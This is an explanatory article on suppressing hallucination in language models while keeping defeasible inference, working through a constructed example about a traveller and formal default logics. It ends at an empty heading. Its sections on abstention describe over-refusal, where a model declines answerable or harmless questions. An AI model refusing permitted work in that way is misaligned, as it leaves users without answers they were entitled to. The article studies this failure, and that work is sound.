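# Suppressing hallucination in language models without losing useful defeasible inference

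## What hallucination, abstention and defeasible inference mean

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. A model's output often goes beyond its input, and researchers call a statement in that output a *hallucination* if it is false or unsupported by the source the model was given. Developers try to suppress hallucinations by, for instance, training a model to answer "I don't know" or restricting it to what a document states. Both measures can also suppress *defeasible inference*, which means drawing conclusions that are reasonable given the present information but may need to be withdrawn when more arrives. People draw such conclusions whenever they read, and a model that could not do so would interpret text poorly.

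Take a constructed example. A company file contains one sentence about a trip: "Dana flew to Oslo on Monday for Tuesday's board meeting." Someone asks a model what Dana did, and the model might produce any of these outputs:

- "Dana attended the meeting." The file does not state this. But people who fly to a city for a meeting normally attend it, and nothing in the file marks this trip as an exception.
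- "Dana presented the budget." Nothing in the file points to this, and neither does any general rule about people who fly to board meetings.
- "Dana attended the meeting," again, but after the file has gained a second sentence: "Her plane turned back halfway and landed where it had started."
- "Dana did not sit in seat 14C." This is very probably true, but only because a plane has many seats and she needed one of them.

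A *default* is a rule that normally holds but allows exceptions, such as "birds fly". A *default conclusion* is what a default supports in a given case when nothing known blocks it, such as Dana's attendance. The budget claim is a *fabrication*, a specific claim that neither the source nor any applicable general rule supports. If the file had called Dana the finance director, the claim might not be a fabrication, since finance directors normally present budgets. The sentence about the plane is a *defeater*, information that removes the support for a default conclusion. The seat claim rests only on a base rate, which is how often such a thing is true in general, before any evidence about Dana.

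### Two senses of hallucination

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, distinguish two meanings of "hallucination". Text can be *non-factual*, when world knowledge does not support it, or *unfaithful*, when it does not adhere to the input. Text can easily be one without the other. For example, if a passage states that water has a smell, a summary that calls water odorless is factual but unfaithful.

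Dana's trip also shows that whether a claim is true is separate from whether the model had good reason to make it. Suppose she did present the budget and the file merely omits it. The budget claim is then true, but the model had no more reason to make it than if it were false. Now suppose she landed in Oslo but spent Tuesday in bed with a fever. "Dana attended the meeting" is then false, a hallucination in the non-factual sense, although a careful colleague with the same file would have believed it too. Checking claims only against the facts will therefore reject some good inferences and accept some fabrications that happen to be true.

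*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces the term "hallucination" to computer vision, where it had a positive sense and meant filling in the missing detail of an image. For text, the survey defines hallucination as content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source. It calls such content *intrinsic* if it contradicts the source and *extrinsic* if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. "Dana flew to Bergen" would be intrinsic, and the budget claim is extrinsic. The attendance claim is harder to classify, because the answer depends on what it takes for a source to support a claim.

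The strict answer, *literalism*, accepts only what a source states outright or strictly entails. By that standard, the attendance claim is no more acceptable than the budget claim. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) were less strict. They did not count paraphrases, or information that a reader can infer from the document, as hallucination. Their definition can include default conclusions, though it does not specify how strong the inference has to be. They classed additions that a reader could not infer from the document as hallucinations, but argued that a summary may draw on background knowledge in this way as long as the result is factual. For example, a model's summary of an article about a London mayoral election correctly gave the year as 2016, which the article never mentioned.

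Researchers disagree about whether factual error counts as hallucination. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, includes both factuality and faithfulness hallucinations. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, would reserve the word for output that is inconsistent with the model's input or its training data. Their example is a model whose training data ends in September 2023. Asked later about the latest Summer Olympics, it names Tokyo. They do not count this answer as a hallucination because it is out of date but consistent with the training data.

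Much of this disagreement is about what the output should be checked against. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, combine the competing senses into one, inaccurate modelling of a world in a form that the user can observe, and want every evaluation to make clear which reference "world" it assumes. The attendance claim, for example, adds to what the sentence in the file says, but it is what one would expect given the file and ordinary knowledge of business trips. Whether it is true depends on what happened on Tuesday.

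*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) counts only confident errors as hallucinations, because an answer such as "I don't know" or "I am not sure, but maybe" warns the reader. If Dana missed the meeting, "Dana attended the meeting" is a hallucination under this definition, but "I'm not certain, but Dana may have attended" is not. The paper calls a confident error a "semantic illusion" if some rewording of the question produces the right answer, and a "confabulation" if no rewording produces either the right answer or an expression of doubt. This distinction concerns what a model can recall, whereas the distinction between a default conclusion and a fabrication concerns what the evidence supports. A model that recalls everything in a file can still fabricate a budget that the file does not support.

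### Conclusions that new information can remove

The support that a default gives differs in kind from the support that a proof gives. In a valid deduction, the conclusion is true in every situation in which the premises are true. Adding a premise can only narrow down those situations. It cannot bring in a new one in which the conclusion fails, and so whatever followed before still follows. Logicians call this property monotonicity. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001), with Σ for a set of premises, Σ′ for any further premises and φ for a conclusion:

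If Σ ⊨ φ, then Σ ∪ Σ′ ⊨ φ.

The sentence about Dana deductively entails that somebody flew on Monday. That conclusion still follows if a hotel bill, the minutes of the meeting or a weather report is added to the file.

Defeasible inference lacks this property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* defines such reasoning as "rationally compelling but not deductively valid". One way to make this precise is to require that the conclusion be true in the *most normal* situations that fit the premises, rather than in all of them. A new premise can then change which situations count as the most normal, which it could never do in a deduction. With only the first sentence in the file, the most normal situations are those in which the plane lands and Dana goes to her meeting. The second sentence rules these out. In the most normal situations that remain, Dana is somewhere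 other than Oslo on Tuesday, and the old conclusion is false.

The example works only if "flew to Oslo" is read loosely, to mean that Dana boarded a plane bound for Oslo. Read strictly, it implies that Dana arrived, so the second sentence would correct the first instead of defeating an inference from it. A similar example in the encyclopedia is clearer. Someone who is crossing the street will normally reach the other side, but if a truck hits him midway, it is still true that he was crossing.

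In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock treated this as the defining feature of defeasible arguments. A person can rationally reject the conclusion of a defeasible argument while accepting all its premises, which no one can do with a deductive argument. A traveller who has seen only white swans and concludes that all swans are white must drop that conclusion on seeing a black one in Australia, but has no reason to doubt that the earlier swans were white. In the same way, Dana still set out on Monday, and the meeting was still her reason for going.

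Pollock also distinguished two kinds of defeater. A *rebutting* defeater supports the opposite conclusion. The plane's return is one, because people who are back where they started on Monday are normally not in Oslo on Tuesday, though Dana could have taken a later flight there. An *undercutting* defeater breaks the link between the evidence and the conclusion. Suppose the file adds that the travel office enters "board meeting" as the purpose of every trip to Oslo. The stated purpose is then no evidence of why Dana went. This removes the reason to expect her at the meeting but gives no reason to think she stayed away. A model should say that Dana probably did not attend in the first case, and that the file does not settle the matter in the second.

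The absence of a statement can also be evidence when, by convention, the source lists everything relevant. A travel agent who finds no direct flight from Oshkosh to Minsk in the database tells the client that there is none, on the assumption that the database lists every flight. If the Dana file held minutes that name every speaker, and her name were missing, a reader could conclude by default that she did not present the budget. Travel notes have no such convention, so one that doesn't mention the budget is not evidence either way.

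### Two simple rules and what they lose

The most obvious way to stop fabrication is to remove every claim the source does not state. The opposite policy allows every plausible claim. The table shows both policies applied to Dana.

| Output | What speaks for it | Rule that removes unstated claims | Rule that admits plausible claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana attended the meeting | A default about people who travel to meetings | Removes | Admits |
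| Dana presented the budget | Nothing | Removes | Admits |
| Dana attended the meeting, after the plane turned back | A default, now defeated | Removes | Admits, if the rule looks at the claim alone |
| Dana did not sit in seat 14C | The number of seats | Removes | Admits |

The strict rule rejects all four claims, so it excludes the budget claim but also loses the attendance claim. The lenient rule accepts all four, so it keeps the attendance claim but also admits the budget claim, which is plausible for a board meeting. Raising the lenient rule's threshold from "plausible" to "very probable" does not fix this. On a plane with 180 seats, and with no other information about where Dana sat, the seat claim has a probability of 179 in 180, or about 99.4%. Attendance is probably less certain, since some travellers fall ill. A high enough threshold would therefore admit the remark about the seat,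 which nobody asked for, and exclude the one conclusion that a reader of the file would want.

A better rule would have to consider the reasons for and against a claim, as formal logics of defaults do. Literalism is still useful for some tasks. Ji and colleagues note that tolerance for hallucination is very low in summarization and higher in open-ended conversation, and that a hallucinated summary of a patient's information form could endanger the patient. If the form records that a doctor prescribed tablets, a summary should not report that the patient took them, even if patients normally do. Similarly, nobody should compile an official attendance list from travel notes.

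As a general policy, though, literalism rules out far more than it seems to. In an example from Pollock, a woman in a courtyard between two clock towers looks at one clock, turns to the other, and reports that they agree. Strictly, she did not see that they agree, because she could not look at both at once and assumed that the first clock did not jump while she turned her head.

### Declining to answer

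*Abstention* is declining to answer because the answer is unknown or uncertain. It is the right response to "What did Dana present at the meeting?" *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) includes a higher-stakes case, in which a dog's owner writes that a vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give. The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner hasn't given, so the model should ask for it. The evidence for "Did Dana attend?" is also incomplete, but a default fills that gap, whereas no default weight is safe to use for dosing a dog. *RefusalBench* (2025) has a similar case, in which a document omits the name of a company's chief executive and no default can supply it.

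A model commits an *over-refusal* when it declines a question that it could have answered correctly or that the evidence answers by default, as when it answers "I don't know" to "Did Dana attend?" Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) use the term over-abstention in *Know Your Limits*. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), over-refusal refers largely to safety, as when a model declines a harmless question because its wording looks dangerous. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to kill a process on a computer.

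Refusing a harmful request differs from abstaining out of uncertainty, though the wording may be identical, and only abstaining out of uncertainty competes with defeasible inference. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, separate the two with paired requests. Both requests in a pair might ask how to find someone's phone number, but in one the person does not exist, so the model has nothing to report, and in the other the person is real and the model should not help. More evidence can resolve a refusal over uncertainty but not one over harm, because a request for private information does not become acceptable when the model is surer of the answer.

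Many counts of refusals nevertheless mix those caused by doubt about the answer with those caused by a conflict with human values. Wen and colleagues define abstention broadly, as any refusal to answer, and model it with three scores between 0 and 1: how answerable the question is, how confident the model is in its response, and how well the question and response accord with human values. The system abstains completely if any score is 0 and answers if all are 1. Otherwise, a function that the designer chooses combines the scores into a degree of abstention. The combined number doesn't show which score was low, so a reader who sees only the refusal can't tell which kind it was.

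Default conclusions also tend to fall in the middle range, as they are neither certain nor baseless. Wen and colleagues note that some systems apply a threshold there and turn partial abstention into full compliance or full refusal. Such a system might assert flatly that Dana attended or decline to say, but it cannot produce "Dana presumably attended, though the file does not record it." Definitions also differ on how to classify that sentence. Kirichenko and colleagues count communicating uncertainty or caveats as abstention, while most readers would take the sentence for an answer.

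## How logics of default reasoning license and withdraw conclusions

Since the 1970s, logicians and computer scientists have built formal systems in which a conclusion that follows from some premises can stop following when more are added. Some build up a set of beliefs by applying rules, and others compare possible situations by how normal they are. These systems give exact conditions under which "Dana attended the meeting" follows from the file. Several are too cautious, making mistakes that resemble over-refusal.

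### Reiter's default logic

The computer scientist Raymond Reiter devised one of the best-known systems. Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, treated default conclusions as beliefs that later observations may modify or overturn. His defaults have three parts, written A : B / C. The *prerequisite* A must already be established. The *justification* B must be consistent with everything the reasoner ends up believing. If both conditions hold, the reasoner may add the conclusion C. The default about business trips uses the same formula as justification and conclusion, which makes it a *normal* default:

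flew(x) : attends(x) / attends(x)

One default lets us conclude that x attends a meeting if x flew to a city for it and nothing rules out that x attends. A *default theory* combines a set D of such defaults with a set W of facts. For the original file, D contains only this default, and W contains flew(Dana).

The difficulty is that what the reasoner ends up believing depends on which defaults apply, and which defaults apply depends on what the reasoner ends up believing. As Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński (2007), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, explain, Reiter's definition gets around this by testing candidate sets of beliefs. Take a candidate S and discard every default whose justification S contradicts. Treat each remaining default as an ordinary inference rule that leads from A to C. Let Γ(S) be everything that follows from the facts by logic and these rules. The candidate is an *extension*,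 an acceptable set of beliefs, if this procedure gives back exactly the set it started from:

S = Γ(S)

Mathematicians call such a set a fixed point of Γ. Dana's file has two candidates. Write Cn(X) for all the logical consequences of X.

- S₁ = Cn({flew(Dana)}). Nothing in S₁ contradicts attends(Dana), so the default stays, and its prerequisite holds. Γ(S₁) therefore contains attends(Dana), but S₁ does not, so S₁ is not an extension.
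- S₂ = Cn({flew(Dana), attends(Dana)}). The default stays again, and Γ(S₂) is S₂ itself. This is the only extension, so Dana's attendance follows.

If we now add the fact diverted(Dana) and a strict rule that nobody whose plane turned back attends, the facts entail ¬attends(Dana), where ¬ means "not". Any candidate that includes attends(Dana) is then contradictory. A contradictory set blocks every default, so applying the rules to it does not give the same set back. Applying them to the set of facts and their consequences does, because that set contradicts the default's justification and the default adds nothing. The only extension therefore contains ¬attends(Dana), although we have not deleted any fact or rule.

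The fixed-point test also keeps out fabrications. They can get through a weaker test that requires only a minimal set of beliefs that contains the facts, obeys logic and includes the conclusion of every default that applies. Brewka and colleagues show this with an example, adapted here to a trip. Suppose there are no facts, and the only default is to conclude that the traveller used the hotel if it is consistent to believe that the trip went ahead. The belief that the trip did *not* go ahead, with its logical consequences, passes the weaker test because it blocks the only default, even though nothing supports it. It fails the fixed-point test because, with the default blocked and no facts to start from, Γ returns only logical truths.

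The strict rule about planes was too strong, because Dana could have taken a later flight. A default is more realistic:

diverted(x) : ¬attends(x) / ¬attends(x)

But the theory now has two extensions, one in which Dana attends and one in which Dana stays away. Brewka and colleagues get the same result for a professor who chairs her department, when professors normally teach and chairs normally do not. Most people would apply the more specific rule, but default logic does not rank rules by specificity. A designer can write the exception into the general rule by changing its justification to attends(x) ∧ ¬diverted(x), but must do this for every exception that matters.

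Some theories have no extension. One example is a theory whose only default concludes *a* if, for all one knows, *a* is false, since applying the default removes its justification. Default logic is also hard to automate. In ordinary first-order logic, a program that searches for long enough will find a proof of any valid formula. No program can guarantee this for default conclusions, because applying a default requires showing that something does *not* follow.

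### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

New information blocks a normal default only by contradicting its conclusion, so normal defaults can represent Pollock's rebutting defeaters but not his undercutting ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces a standard example to Roderick Chisholm: if something looks red, one may presume that it is red. Testimony from someone who saw the object in daylight and found it white would rebut this conclusion, while learning that all the light in the room is red would undercut it without contradicting it.

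The travel office's habit of entering "board meeting" for every trip to Oslo has the same effect as the red light. It does not contradict attends(Dana), so the normal default still applies and the conclusion stays. The encyclopedia lists this as a weakness of default logic. A designer can again extend the justification, this time by adding the condition that the stated purpose is informative. The philosopher John Horty's more general remedy gives each default a weight. An undercutting defeater is then another default that lowers the weight of its target until the target can no longer apply.

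Pollock's system represents beliefs as points in a graph, with links from reasons to what they support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Pollock's System*, a conclusion is undefeated when the beliefs it directly rests on are undefeated and everything that would defeat it is defeated. A defeated conclusion can therefore be restored. If the travel office adopted its habit only after Dana's trip, the undercutting defeater is defeated and we can again conclude that she attended.

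An argument can defeat itself. Suppose Robert says that the elephant beside him looks pink, but his colour vision is unreliable around pink elephants. If the elephant is pink, Robert's report is no evidence that it is. Pollock rejects all such arguments and does not let them defeat others.

### The Nixon diamond

Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans normally are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. This puzzle is called the Nixon diamond after the shape of its diagram, in which one path from Nixon to the question of pacifism runs through "Quaker" and the other through "Republican". Neither group is a special case of the other, so preferring the more specific default doesn't settle whether Nixon was a pacifist. Default logic therefore gives two extensions, one in which he was a pacifist and one in which he was not.

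A *sceptical* reasoner accepts only what every extension contains, so it draws no conclusion about whether Nixon was a pacifist. A *credulous* reasoner adopts one extension and believes everything in it. Its beliefs are consistent, but its choice of extension is arbitrary. Credulous reasoning suits problems in which each extension is a possible solution, such as diagnosis, where a mechanic wants to know each fault that could explain a noise. It suits factual questions poorly, because two credulous reasoners with the same evidence can assert opposite things with equal confidence.

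Sceptical reasoning gives the right result for Nixon, where the evidence is balanced, but it is overcautious about the diverted flight. Default logic produces two extensions there only because it doesn't give priority to the more specific rule. A sceptical reasoner therefore draws no conclusion about whether Dana attended, although there is good reason in the file to think she did not. A model that abstained whenever two generalizations conflicted would make the same mistake.

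### Postulates for default consequence

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn objected that Pollock's system has no standard of correctness beyond intuitions about particular cases, and the encyclopedia considers the objection equally fair to default logic. A different approach is to ask what any reasonable system must satisfy. Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor, in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics*, wrote α |∼ β for "if α, normally β" and studied conditions on this relation. Six of them define what they call a *preferential* relation:

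| Postulate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Reflexivity | Every statement is a normal consequence of itself |
| Left logical equivalence | Logically equivalent premises have the same normal consequences |
| Right weakening | Whatever logically follows from a normal consequence is also one |
| And | If β and γ are normal consequences of α, so is "β and γ" |
| Or | If γ is a normal consequence of α and of β, it is one of "α or β" |
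| Cautious monotony | If β and γ are normal consequences of α, then γ is one of "α and β" |

Kraus and colleagues proved that a consequence relation is preferential, meaning it satisfies the six postulates, exactly when it can be defined by ordering possible states by normality and accepting what is true in all the most normal states that fit the premises.

Default logic violates the "Or" rule. If Smith is either Amish or Quaker, and both are normally pacifists, Smith is presumably a pacifist. But default logic can't draw this conclusion, because neither default applies until "Smith is Amish" or "Smith is Quaker" is established. This is another form of overcaution, since the conclusion would follow in either case.

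Cautious monotony means that learning something one already expected should not make one withdraw any other conclusion. In an example from Kraus and colleagues, someone expects rain tonight and also expects a horse called Fireball to win tomorrow. That person should still expect Fireball to win if it rains. Default logic can also violate this postulate. Suppose there are no facts and two defaults: presume p, and, given "p or q", presume ¬p. The only extension contains p, and therefore "p or q". Now add "p or q" as a fact. The second default no longer needs p to establish its prerequisite, so a second extension appears that contains ¬p. A sceptical reasoner therefore withdraws p after learning something that p entails. Reading "normally" as "with a probability above some fixed threshold" can violate the postulate too.

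The six postulates are still too weak on their own. Suppose the only rule is that people who fly to a meeting normally attend it. It does not follow from the postulates that people who fly to a meeting *in an aisle seat* normally attend it, because some orderings of situations make aisle-seat travellers abnormal. Every actual traveller has countless irrelevant properties of this kind, so a system that stopped here would abstain on almost every real case. Lehmann and Magidor, in *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?*, therefore require *rational monotony* as well:

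If α |∼ γ, and it is not the case that α |∼ ¬β, then α ∧ β |∼ γ.

New information can remove a conclusion only if the reasoner had expected that information to be false. Suppose a reasoner concludes that someone flying to an event will attend it. Learning that the flight was diverted can remove this conclusion, because people presume that planes reach their destinations. Learning that the traveller has an aisle seat has no effect, since nobody presumes that travellers avoid aisle seats.

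Undercutting defeaters raise a difficulty for rational monotony. Suppose a reader infers attendance from the stated purpose of a trip, with no view on whether travel offices record purposes carefully, and then learns that this office doesn't. This contradicts nothing the reader believed, so by rational monotony the conclusion should survive, although the evidence for it is gone. Lehmann, in *Another perspective on Default Reasoning*, shows more generally that a default with an extra condition in its justification cannot satisfy rational monotony unless the reasoner also presumes that condition. He concludes that such defaults are better avoided. Another answer is that anyone who relies on a record presumes, at least tacitly, that it is informative. The news about the office then contradicts something the reader presumed, and rational monotony allows the conclusion to be withdrawn.

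### Why the more specific rule wins

Rational monotony limits which systems are acceptable but does not single one out. Lehmann and Magidor's *rational closure* does, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed the same construction under the name *System Z*. It sorts rules by how exceptional the cases they describe are. Take three rules:

- Birds fly.
- Penguins are birds.
- Penguins do not fly.

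The test first treats all three rules, "birds fly", "penguins are birds" and "penguins do not fly", as strict. A bird can exist under these rules, because a flying bird that is not a penguin breaks none of them, so "birds fly" gets rank 0. A penguin cannot exist, because it would be a bird and would therefore both fly and not fly. Penguins are therefore exceptional, and the two rules about them move up. The test is then repeated without "birds fly". A penguin that is a flightless bird breaks neither of the remaining rules, so both get rank 1.

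Possible situations also get ranks. A situation that breaks no rule has rank 0. Any other situation ranks one above the highest-ranked rule it breaks.

| Situation | Rules it breaks | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| A flying bird that is not a penguin | None | 0 |
| A flightless bird that is not a penguin | Birds fly | 1 |
| A penguin that is a flightless bird | Birds fly | 1 |
| A penguin that is a flying bird | Penguins do not fly | 2 |
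| A flightless penguin that is not a bird | Penguins are birds | 2 |

A conclusion follows if it holds in all the lowest-ranked situations that fit the premises. If Tweety is a bird, those situations have rank 0, and Tweety flies in them. If Tweety is a penguin, they have rank 1, and Tweety is a flightless bird in them. The more specific rule takes priority without anyone specifying that it should, because the ranks are derived from the rules. Irrelevant details don't change the conclusions, so green birds still fly and black penguins still do not. The system also does not infer that a flightless bird is a penguin.

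The same calculation applies to the diverted flight. Travellers whose planes turn back cannot satisfy both the general rule for travellers and the specific rule for their case. The specific rule therefore gets the higher rank, so we conclude that Dana did not attend. For Nixon, both rules have rank 0, and he breaks one of them whether or not he is a pacifist. Neither conclusion follows under rational closure, which Lehmann and Magidor consider correct.

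Rational closure also takes fairly little computation. For n rules, Lehmann and Magidor's algorithm needs on the order of n² tests of whether a set of formulas is satisfiable. Each test can be hard in general, but the whole computation takes only polynomial time for rules in Horn form, such as "if this and that hold, then so does the other". Deciding what follows from the six postulates alone is already co-NP-complete, as hard as deciding whether a propositional formula is always true.

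### The drowning problem

If we add the rule that birds have wings, it gets rank 0, like "birds fly". A flightless penguin with wings breaks "birds fly" and has rank 1. A flightless penguin without wings breaks both rules but also has rank 1, because only the highest-ranked broken rule counts. The two situations tie, so nothing follows about whether penguins have wings. This is the *drowning problem*, in which one exception blocks every other rule of the same rank. Tan (2013), in *Exceptional Subclasses in Qualitative Probability*, found the same fault in a later variant, System Z⁺, which treats penguins as exceptional in every other respect once they are exceptional with respect to flying.

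The same thing happens with Dana. Suppose another rule says that people who fly to meetings normally pack a bag. After her plane turns back, she is an exceptional traveller, and rational closure no longer supports the conclusion that she packed one, even though the plane turned back after she had set out and this has no bearing on her packing. A model would behave the same way if it learned that one expectation about a trip had failed and then declined every other question about the trip that the file did not answer outright.

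Lehmann and Magidor defend this caution on the grounds that a missing conclusion is easier to correct than an unwarranted one. In their example, most Swedes are tall and blond, and Jon is a short Swede. Rational closure gives no reason to expect him to be blond. If most short Swedes turn out to be blond, someone can add that rule. But if the system had already presumed that short Swedes are blond, and only half of them are, there would be no rule to add. "Short Swedes are normally not blond" would be false, and their formal language cannot express that there is no tendency either way. The argument therefore depends on a limit of the language. A system that could store "do not presume anything about the hair of short Swedes" could draw the inference and withdraw it later.

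The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a growing consensus that the drowning problem should not be "solved". Suppose birds normally have strong forelimb muscles, and Tweety is a bird that does not fly. It would be rash to infer that Tweety has these muscles, since they are probably connected with flying. Dana's trip is similar. Travellers normally claim their fares as an expense, but the airline may refund the ticket when a plane turns back.

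These examples justify caution only where there is reason to suspect a connection. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* argues that blocking inheritance completely makes a theory of defaults too weak. In one of its examples, yellow things are normally easy to see. A yellow penguin is exceptional as a bird but not as a yellow thing, yet such a theory stops applying the rule about yellow things to it, along with the rules about birds.

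The problem also affects reasoning about norms. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) finds that in a recent logic, a general obligation disappears because of its exceptions, so it can no longer be used to check whether a person has complied.

### Recovering the lost conclusions

Lehmann's remedy, *lexicographic closure*, keeps the ranks of the rules but counts how many rules a situation breaks at each rank. It compares the counts at the highest rank first and looks at lower ranks only to break ties. For penguins that are birds, the counts are:

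| Penguin | Rank-1 rules broken | Rank-0 rules broken | Rank in System Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flightless, with wings | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flightless, without wings | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Flying, with wings | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The most normal penguin is now a flightless one with wings, so penguins have wings and still do not fly. By the same count, Dana packed a bag. Lehmann connects the two closures with two readings of a default. "Birds fly" can mean that *typical* birds fly, which has no bearing on a bird known to be atypical. It can also mean that one should presume any given bird flies unless there is evidence against it, in which case each rule holds until there is evidence against that rule in particular. He regards rational closure as the correct account of the typicality reading and lexicographic closure as an account of the presumption reading.

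Recovering these conclusions can take a lot of computation, because the method may have to compare a very large number of sets of rules. Deciding whether a conclusion is in the lexicographic closure is both NP-hard and co-NP-hard. The problem lies in the class Δ₂ᵖ, so a polynomial number of steps would suffice if each step could consult a solver for NP problems. Lehmann describes rational closure as a "quick and dirty approximation" to lexicographic closure.

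Lexicographic closure is also sensitive to how the defaults are written. Suppose the only default is "the flight was punctual and the hotel was good", and we learn that at least one part is false. The default is then violated, and nothing follows about which part failed. But if we also include "the flight was punctual" as a separate default, which the original already implied, the same information leads to the conclusion that the flight was punctual and the hotel was bad. Lehmann thinks that any system based on the presumption reading will have this problem.

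Other methods put back only the rules that had no part in the conflict. *Argumentative inference in uncertain and inconsistent knowledge bases* (2013) describes one that works through layers of information, starting with the most reliable. It accepts that Tweety is a penguin, and then that penguins are flightless birds. The next layer contains "birds fly" and "birds have wings". Because adding this layer would cause a contradiction, the method sets all of it aside, then restores "birds have wings", which plays no part in a contradiction, but not "birds fly". Wording matters here too, because the single rule "birds fly and have wings" would not be restored.

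A logic needs to recover the conclusion that penguins have wings while still respecting the priorities among rules. *Possibility and Necessity Functions over Non-classical Logics* (2013) applies a logic that tolerates contradictions to the same rules. It follows that penguins have wings, but also that they both fly and do not fly, because nothing gives the rule about penguins precedence.

The recovery can take less computation in a restricted language, such as a description logic, which represents classes of things and the relations between them. *A Polynomial Time Subsumption Algorithm for Nominal Safe ELO⊥ under Rational Closure* (2018) describes a method based on inheritance networks, which are diagrams of links such as "penguins are birds". The method avoids drowning and remains tractable in a simple description logic for which, the paper reports, no tractable procedure for lexicographic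 closure is known. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that inheritance networks cannot represent undercutting defeaters. They also violate cautious monotony, because an explicit link outweighs a chain of links that leads to the same conclusion.

Default logic does not have the drowning problem. A penguin has wings in every extension, because nothing contradicts the rule that birds have them. But default logic lacks a way to prefer one conflicting rule over another, which Horty supplies by adding priorities between defaults. If "penguins do not fly" has priority over "birds fly", only the extension with a winged, flightless penguin remains. The family of systems known as *defeasible logic* works similarly. A rule can establish its conclusion only if stronger rules override any applicable rules for the opposite.

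Someone has to supply the priorities, and Lehmann and Magidor observe that it takes an expert to arrange defaults in Reiter's logic so that the right ones take precedence. Horty's system can also derive priorities from further defaults, which shifts some of that work into the rules. Priorities do not make first-order default logic easier to automate, since theories without priorities are a special case of theories with them.

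Formal argumentation, which the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung put on an abstract footing in 1995, reduces the problem to arguments and the attacks between them. Consider three arguments about Dana:

- A: She flew to Oslo for the meeting, so she attended.
- B: Her plane turned back, so she did not attend.
- C: A boarding pass shows that she caught another flight that evening, so the return of her plane does not show that she was absent.

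B attacks A, and C attacks B. A cautious reasoner first accepts the arguments that nothing attacks, in this case only C. The reasoner then adds every argument whose attackers are all attacked by arguments already accepted. This adds A, because C attacks B, the only attacker of A. The process stops there, and its result is the *grounded extension*, {A, C}. Because it includes A, the reasoner can again presume that Dana attended.

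The grounded extension includes an argument that penguins have wings because nothing attacks it. In the Nixon diamond, the two arguments attack each other, so neither is included and the grounded extension is empty. Dung also defines *preferred extensions*, the largest sets of arguments that contain no internal attacks and counter every attack from outside. The diamond has two of these, so a reasoner must again choose between sceptical and credulous reasoning.

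Finding the grounded extension is easy once the arguments have been constructed, because each round adds at least one argument, so there can be no more rounds than arguments. Constructing the arguments and deciding which attacks succeed is harder. Dung's framework does not distinguish rebutting from undercutting attacks or represent which of two arguments is stronger. Gerard Vreeswijk later added preferences between arguments, and Henry Prakken's system ASPIC⁺ distinguishes kinds of attack.

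### What a default conclusion needs

These accounts all require three things for a default conclusion: a rule that applies to the case, an established prerequisite for that rule, and no undefeated defeater against it. They differ mostly in how they treat defeaters, especially in whether an exception in one respect counts against a rule about another. Some systems also allow inferences beyond those the three conditions suggest. In rational closure, for instance, the rule that birds fly can also be used backwards to conclude that something that doesn't fly is presumably not a bird.

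None of these logics provides a way to check whether its rules are true. Lehmann and Magidor leave open where the rules come from, but suggest that they could come from causal knowledge, conventions of speech or statistics. A system that applied a false rule correctly would still draw false conclusions. The conclusion about Dana's attendance is therefore only as well supported as the generalization about people who fly to meetings.

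Given that generalization and the original file, "Dana attended the meeting" meets all three conditions. No rule supports "Dana presented the budget." A rule might support "Dana attended Wednesday's workshop," since people who travel to workshops normally attend them, but the file does not establish that she travelled to one. Once the plane has turned back, "Dana attended the meeting" still has its rule and its prerequisite. It fails only because of the defeater, and a boarding pass for the evening flight would restore the conclusion.

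## Why a probable claim may still lack support

Working with defaults takes a stock of rules and a search for defeaters. Probability looks simpler, because a single cutoff could sort every claim. Philosophers call the rule "believe what is probable enough" the *Lockean thesis*. Hawthorne and Bovens (1999), in *The preface, the lottery, and the logic of belief*, trace it to John Locke, who held that belief corresponds to a sufficiently high degree of confidence. If P(A) is the probability of A on the present evidence, and t is a threshold below 1, the thesis is:

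Believe A if and only if P(A) ≥ t.

### The lottery paradox

In 1961 the philosopher Henry Kyburg described a puzzle for this rule. Suppose a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets, exactly one ticket wins, and the threshold is 0.99. Each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing, so someone who follows the rule believes of each ticket that it will lose. They also believe that some ticket will win, since that is certain. If anyone who may believe two claims may also believe their conjunction, this person may combine the 1,000 beliefs into the belief that no ticket will win, which contradicts their belief that one will.

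A larger lottery recreates the problem at any stricter threshold. At 0.9999, 100,000 tickets are enough. Kyburg responded by denying that beliefs can always be combined. "No ticket will win" has a probability of zero, so the Lockean thesis alone never justifies believing it. But in a 1,000-ticket lottery, the believer still holds 1,001 beliefs and knows that they cannot all be true.

Dana's 180-seat plane is like a lottery with 180 tickets. An assistant with a threshold of 0.99 would answer "no" if asked, for each seat in turn, whether Dana sat there, but it would also say that she sat somewhere on the plane. Of its 180 answers about the seats, 179 would be correct. That meets the threshold, so any problem with these answers must be something other than their accuracy.

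### Support and the need for explanation

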